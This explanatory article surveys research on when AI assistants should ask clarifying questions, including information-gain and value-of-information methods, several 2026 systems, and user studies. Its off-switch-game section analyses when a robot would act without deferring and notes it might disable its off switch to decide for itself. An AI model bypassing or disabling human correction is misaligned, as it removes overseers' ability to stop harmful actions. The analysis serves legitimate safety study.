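The choice of probabilities mattered more than the formula. Leaving out the subtracted term lowered performance by 13 points, while replacing the filtered, equally weighted list with the model's own distribution lowered it by 44 and made the system slightly worse than direct prompting. However, all six models date from 2024, and Filbry and colleagues later found that reasoning models do about as well at this game with a single detailed prompt.

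The film test is closer to what an assistant does. OpenAI's o3 turned the ratings of 200 real film-watchers into written profiles, and a language model played each person. The assistant asked five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option. After each answer it recommended ten films, which the model playing the user rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from direct prompting, most clearly when the assistant and the simulated user were different kinds of model. Scoring questions by answer entropy alone did not improve on direct prompting. BED-LLM's advantage was smaller than in 20 Questions, and no real person answered the questions or rated the recommendations.

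### Stopping too soon

Suppose a visitor is equally likely to want cocoa, noodles, soup or an orange. A question that splits the four in half is worth 1 bit, and two such questions identify the goal. Now suppose the model puts 0.97 on cocoa and 0.01 on each of the others. It expects the answer that includes cocoa with probability 0.98, so the same question appears to be worth

$$-0.98\log_2 0.98 - 0.02\log_2 0.02 \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}.$$

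An assistant that charges 0.2 bits per question would not ask it. It would make cocoa and be wrong three times in four.

The overconfidence also changes which question ranks highest. "Do you want cocoa?" is worth 0.81 bits, less than the even split, but ranks above it under the model's probabilities, with an estimated value of 0.19 bits. That is still below the 0.2 threshold for asking, so the assistant asks nothing. BED-LLM's equal weights prevent this particular mistake, although they discard other information.

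*VISTA* (2026), a system that learns people's values from a few survey questions, has a stopping rule that is less affected by overconfident initial probabilities. It stops when the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of what the best first question was worth. If that fraction were a fifth, the assistant in the kitchen would ask its first question despite the low score of 0.19, because the rule compares later scores with that first score rather than with a fixed threshold. However, the rule doesn't account for how much a question bothers the person or how serious a mistake would be.

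### Pricing a question by what it would change

Bits don't measure consequences. Learning which of two brands of marshmallow a person prefers can be worth as much information as learning whether they have a nut allergy. The value of information, an older idea from decision theory, counts only the improvement in what the assistant does next. If $U(g,d)$ is how good action $d$ is for a person with goal $g$,

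$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(g,d) \mid a,q] - \max_d \mathbb{E}[U(g,d)].$$

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate these quantities and ask a question only if its value exceeded a fixed penalty for asking. Suppose four drinks are equally likely and the right one earns one point. Acting at once earns 0.25 points on average, and acting after a question that splits the drinks into two pairs earns 0.5, so the question is worth 0.25 points. The overconfident model's estimates are 0.97 before the question and 0.98 after it, which puts the question's value at only 0.01. An assistant with inaccurate probabilities can therefore still skip a useful question when value is measured in points instead of bits.

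Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. One alternative was to ask questions until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The best threshold fell from 0.9 when the penalty for each question was low to 0.5 when it was high.

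With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, the rule beat the best alternative at a cost of 0.05 per question, earning 5.01 points against 3.65, but did worse at higher costs. It earned 1.38 points against 2.28 at a cost of 0.10, and lost 0.96 points at 0.20, where asking nothing would have earned zero. With correct probabilities, the rule can't do worse on average than acting at once, because it calls for a question only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. So the loss must come from chance or from overestimating the value of the answers.

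Overconfidence that arises after the answer could also cause that. Suppose two goals are equally likely and an answer justifies raising the probability of one to 0.6. If the model predicts that it would then be 95% sure of that goal, it values the question at 0.45 points when the true value is 0.10. Dong and colleagues got each predicted posterior by showing the model an imagined answer and asking for new probabilities. They found its stated beliefs reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases.

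*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the person corrects the assistant after it acts. Its system, REVOIR, plays an assistance game like the one in Hadfield-Menell's 2016 paper. It keeps a short list of possible intentions in ordinary language, and the model rates how well each fits the conversation. The ratings are in words because token probabilities respond to typos and text length. REVOIR then simulates how the person would respond to a question and to an immediate attempt, and picks whichever leads to the better result after accounting for its drawbacks.

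On ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised information gain and one that asked until entropy fell far enough both gave answers almost as good as REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users of a small Llama model correct wrong answers, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

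Reasoning alone didn't lead to better decisions about whether to ask a question. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings, and its answers improved little. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to work out its answer rather than to check whether the request was clear. So although reasoning models have updated their beliefs well in other tests, that may not be enough to make an assistant ask.

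REVOIR and the rule from Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead, so they can skip a question that is useful only when followed by another. Suppose everyone in the kitchen would accept tea, worth 0.6 points. After one question that rules out half the possible drinks, the best guess at the right drink is worth only 0.5. The assistant would still serve tea, so these rules give the question no value. But a second question would identify the right drink, which is worth a full point. A rule based on information gain would ask both questions.

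### Asking too much

An assistant that updates too little has the opposite problem and may ask unnecessary questions. Suppose cocoa and noodles are equally likely and the visitor answers "sweet", which favours cocoa by 9 to 1. The probability of cocoa should rise to 0.90. A second, independent question of the same quality would not improve the decision, because even a contrary answer would only make the two goals equally likely again, and the assistant could still make cocoa.

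With an update slope of 0.4, the probability rises only to 0.71. If the assistant expects to use the next answer fully, it estimates that a second question would raise the probability from 0.71 to 0.90 on average, a gain of 0.19. It therefore asks again, and the visitor repeats that they want something sweet. Never asking also has a drawback, because the assistant's recommendations stay close to what most people like. In the flight task of Qiu and colleagues, such recommendations suited travellers with common tastes and failed the others.

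*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) shows both drawbacks in one experiment. Its system builds on BED-LLM but has the model write its likelihoods out as numbers, and it looks several questions ahead through a tree of possible conversations. It also softens each likelihood using the published formula $P' = 0.7P + 0.3$, which raises a likelihood of 0 to 0.3 and leaves a likelihood of 1 unchanged. An answer that flatly contradicts one hypothesis and fits another perfectly therefore favors the second by only 3.3 to 1. This deliberate under-updating keeps one wrong or ambiguous answer from eliminating the true hypothesis.

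The researchers compared CA-BED with an earlier method, Uncertainty of Thoughts, using DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each and on 20 Questions with 111 targets. Uncertainty of Thoughts divides the goals into those that fit an answer and those that don't.

| Method | Stops at | Murders solved | Turns | Targets found | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier method, likelihoods of 0 or 1 | 1.0 | 29% | 2.7 | 60% | 7.2 |
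| earlier method, softened | 1.0 | 41% | 10.0 | 89% | 19.8 |
| earlier method, softened | 0.8 | 33% | 5.3 | 90% | 12.8 |
| CA-BED | 0.8 | 46% | 7.9 | 83% | 12.8 |

With hard likelihoods, the earlier method reached certainty after a few questions and was often wrong. With softened likelihoods, it could never reach its stopping threshold of 1.0, because no goal's probability fell to zero, so it used almost all of the 10 or 20 turns allowed. The last seven turns brought no improvement in 20 Questions, but the extra turns raised success by eight points in the murder mysteries, so whether they were wasted there depends on how burdensome each question is. A stopping threshold therefore suits only the likelihoods the designer chose it for.

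CA-BED beat direct prompting by 21.8 points on average over the two games and took 1.8 more turns. In 20 Questions, with GPT-5.4-nano asking the questions, CA-BED raised the success rate from 29% to 82%. It is less clear whether CA-BED asked better questions. When Arnould and colleagues gave finished transcripts of the murder game to a reasoning model, it named the culprit in 95% of the direct-prompting transcripts and 43% of the CA-BED transcripts. They suggest that direct prompting often tests a guess outright, which leaves a confirmation in the transcript. If that is right, the directly prompted model had enough evidence to name the culprit in many of the games it lost, but failed to do so.

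The performance of CA-BED's multiple-choice version depends heavily on the answer options. In 20 Questions, it found 89% of the targets in 8.8 turns. In the murder mysteries, it solved only 38%, apparently because the model wrote overlapping options, which made its likelihoods for them wrong.

### Letting a person intervene

Besides asking or acting, an assistant can announce what it plans to do and wait for an objection. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this choice for a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and being switched off is worth 0. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

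$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

The argument requires that the robot's only goal is the person's good, that the robot is uncertain whether the action is good, and that the person knows $U$ and bases the decision on it. If the person always decides correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The mathematics is the same as for a free question, whose expected value can't be negative either.

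Suppose an assistant is about to order an ordinary chocolate cake. The cake is worth 10 points to most shoppers but −20 to one who needs gluten-free flour. The table gives the points the assistant expects from the order, depending on the probability it assigns to the cake being suitable.

| Belief that the cake is suitable | Order now | Wait for a flawless shopper | Wait for a shopper who errs 5% of the time |
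|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

At a probability of 0.80, the assistant has a strong reason to wait, even for a shopper who sometimes makes mistakes. At 0.99, ordering looks better than waiting if the shopper errs 5% of the time. If the correct probability is 0.80, the overconfident assistant loses an average of 3.4 points by not waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the limiting case, a robot that is certain of the person's preferences has a reason to avoid deferring unless the person is perfectly rational, because it expects any objection to be a mistake. A short list of goals has the same effect, because an assistant that never considered gluten-free flour gives it a probability of zero.

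Making the assistant as uncertain as possible would leave it with little idea which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who could make the robot more or less sure than its evidence justified. The results were best when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior, so a designer needs calibrated probabilities for this purpose. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but lowered the value of what it did, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

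The 2016 results on human error assume that the robot's belief follows a normal distribution and that people err less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of its belief and the person's irrationality. The original model is also limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn the person's goal another way might disable the switch, learn the goal, and then decide for itself. The argument also concerns an agent that maximises expected value, so it applies more directly to a controller like REVOIR's than to a chat model, whose actions may not follow from the beliefs it states.

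### Evidence from real users

People playing the assistant don't always ask before they act. Lin and colleagues paired paid online workers for a six-round game in which one booked flights for the other. In each round after the first, the player booking could guess or ask for a description of the best flight. Wrong guesses lost points, and correct guesses made without asking earned extra. The 813 games produced 2,568 descriptions, about three per game, so the pairs completed nearly half the rounds without one.

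In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how answering clarifying questions affects the person who answers them. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds for cycling, each with three fixed requirements in writing. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one recommendation per decision, and two of the three recommendations broke a requirement.

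Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered, even though the question was about a different detail. The recommendations they saw also fitted their stated preferences, so these effects could come from being asked, from the better fit, or from both.

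Neither expected information gain nor the value of information, as these systems compute it, accounts for this drawback. REVOIR prompts its simulated users to correct any answer that doesn't match their intention, and the off-switch game assumes that a person's vigilance doesn't depend on what the robot asked beforehand. In the cake example, waiting was worth 7.4 points when the shopper let an unsuitable cake through 5% of the time. If a few friendly questions about icing made them overlook the flour half the time, waiting would be worth 5.6 points.
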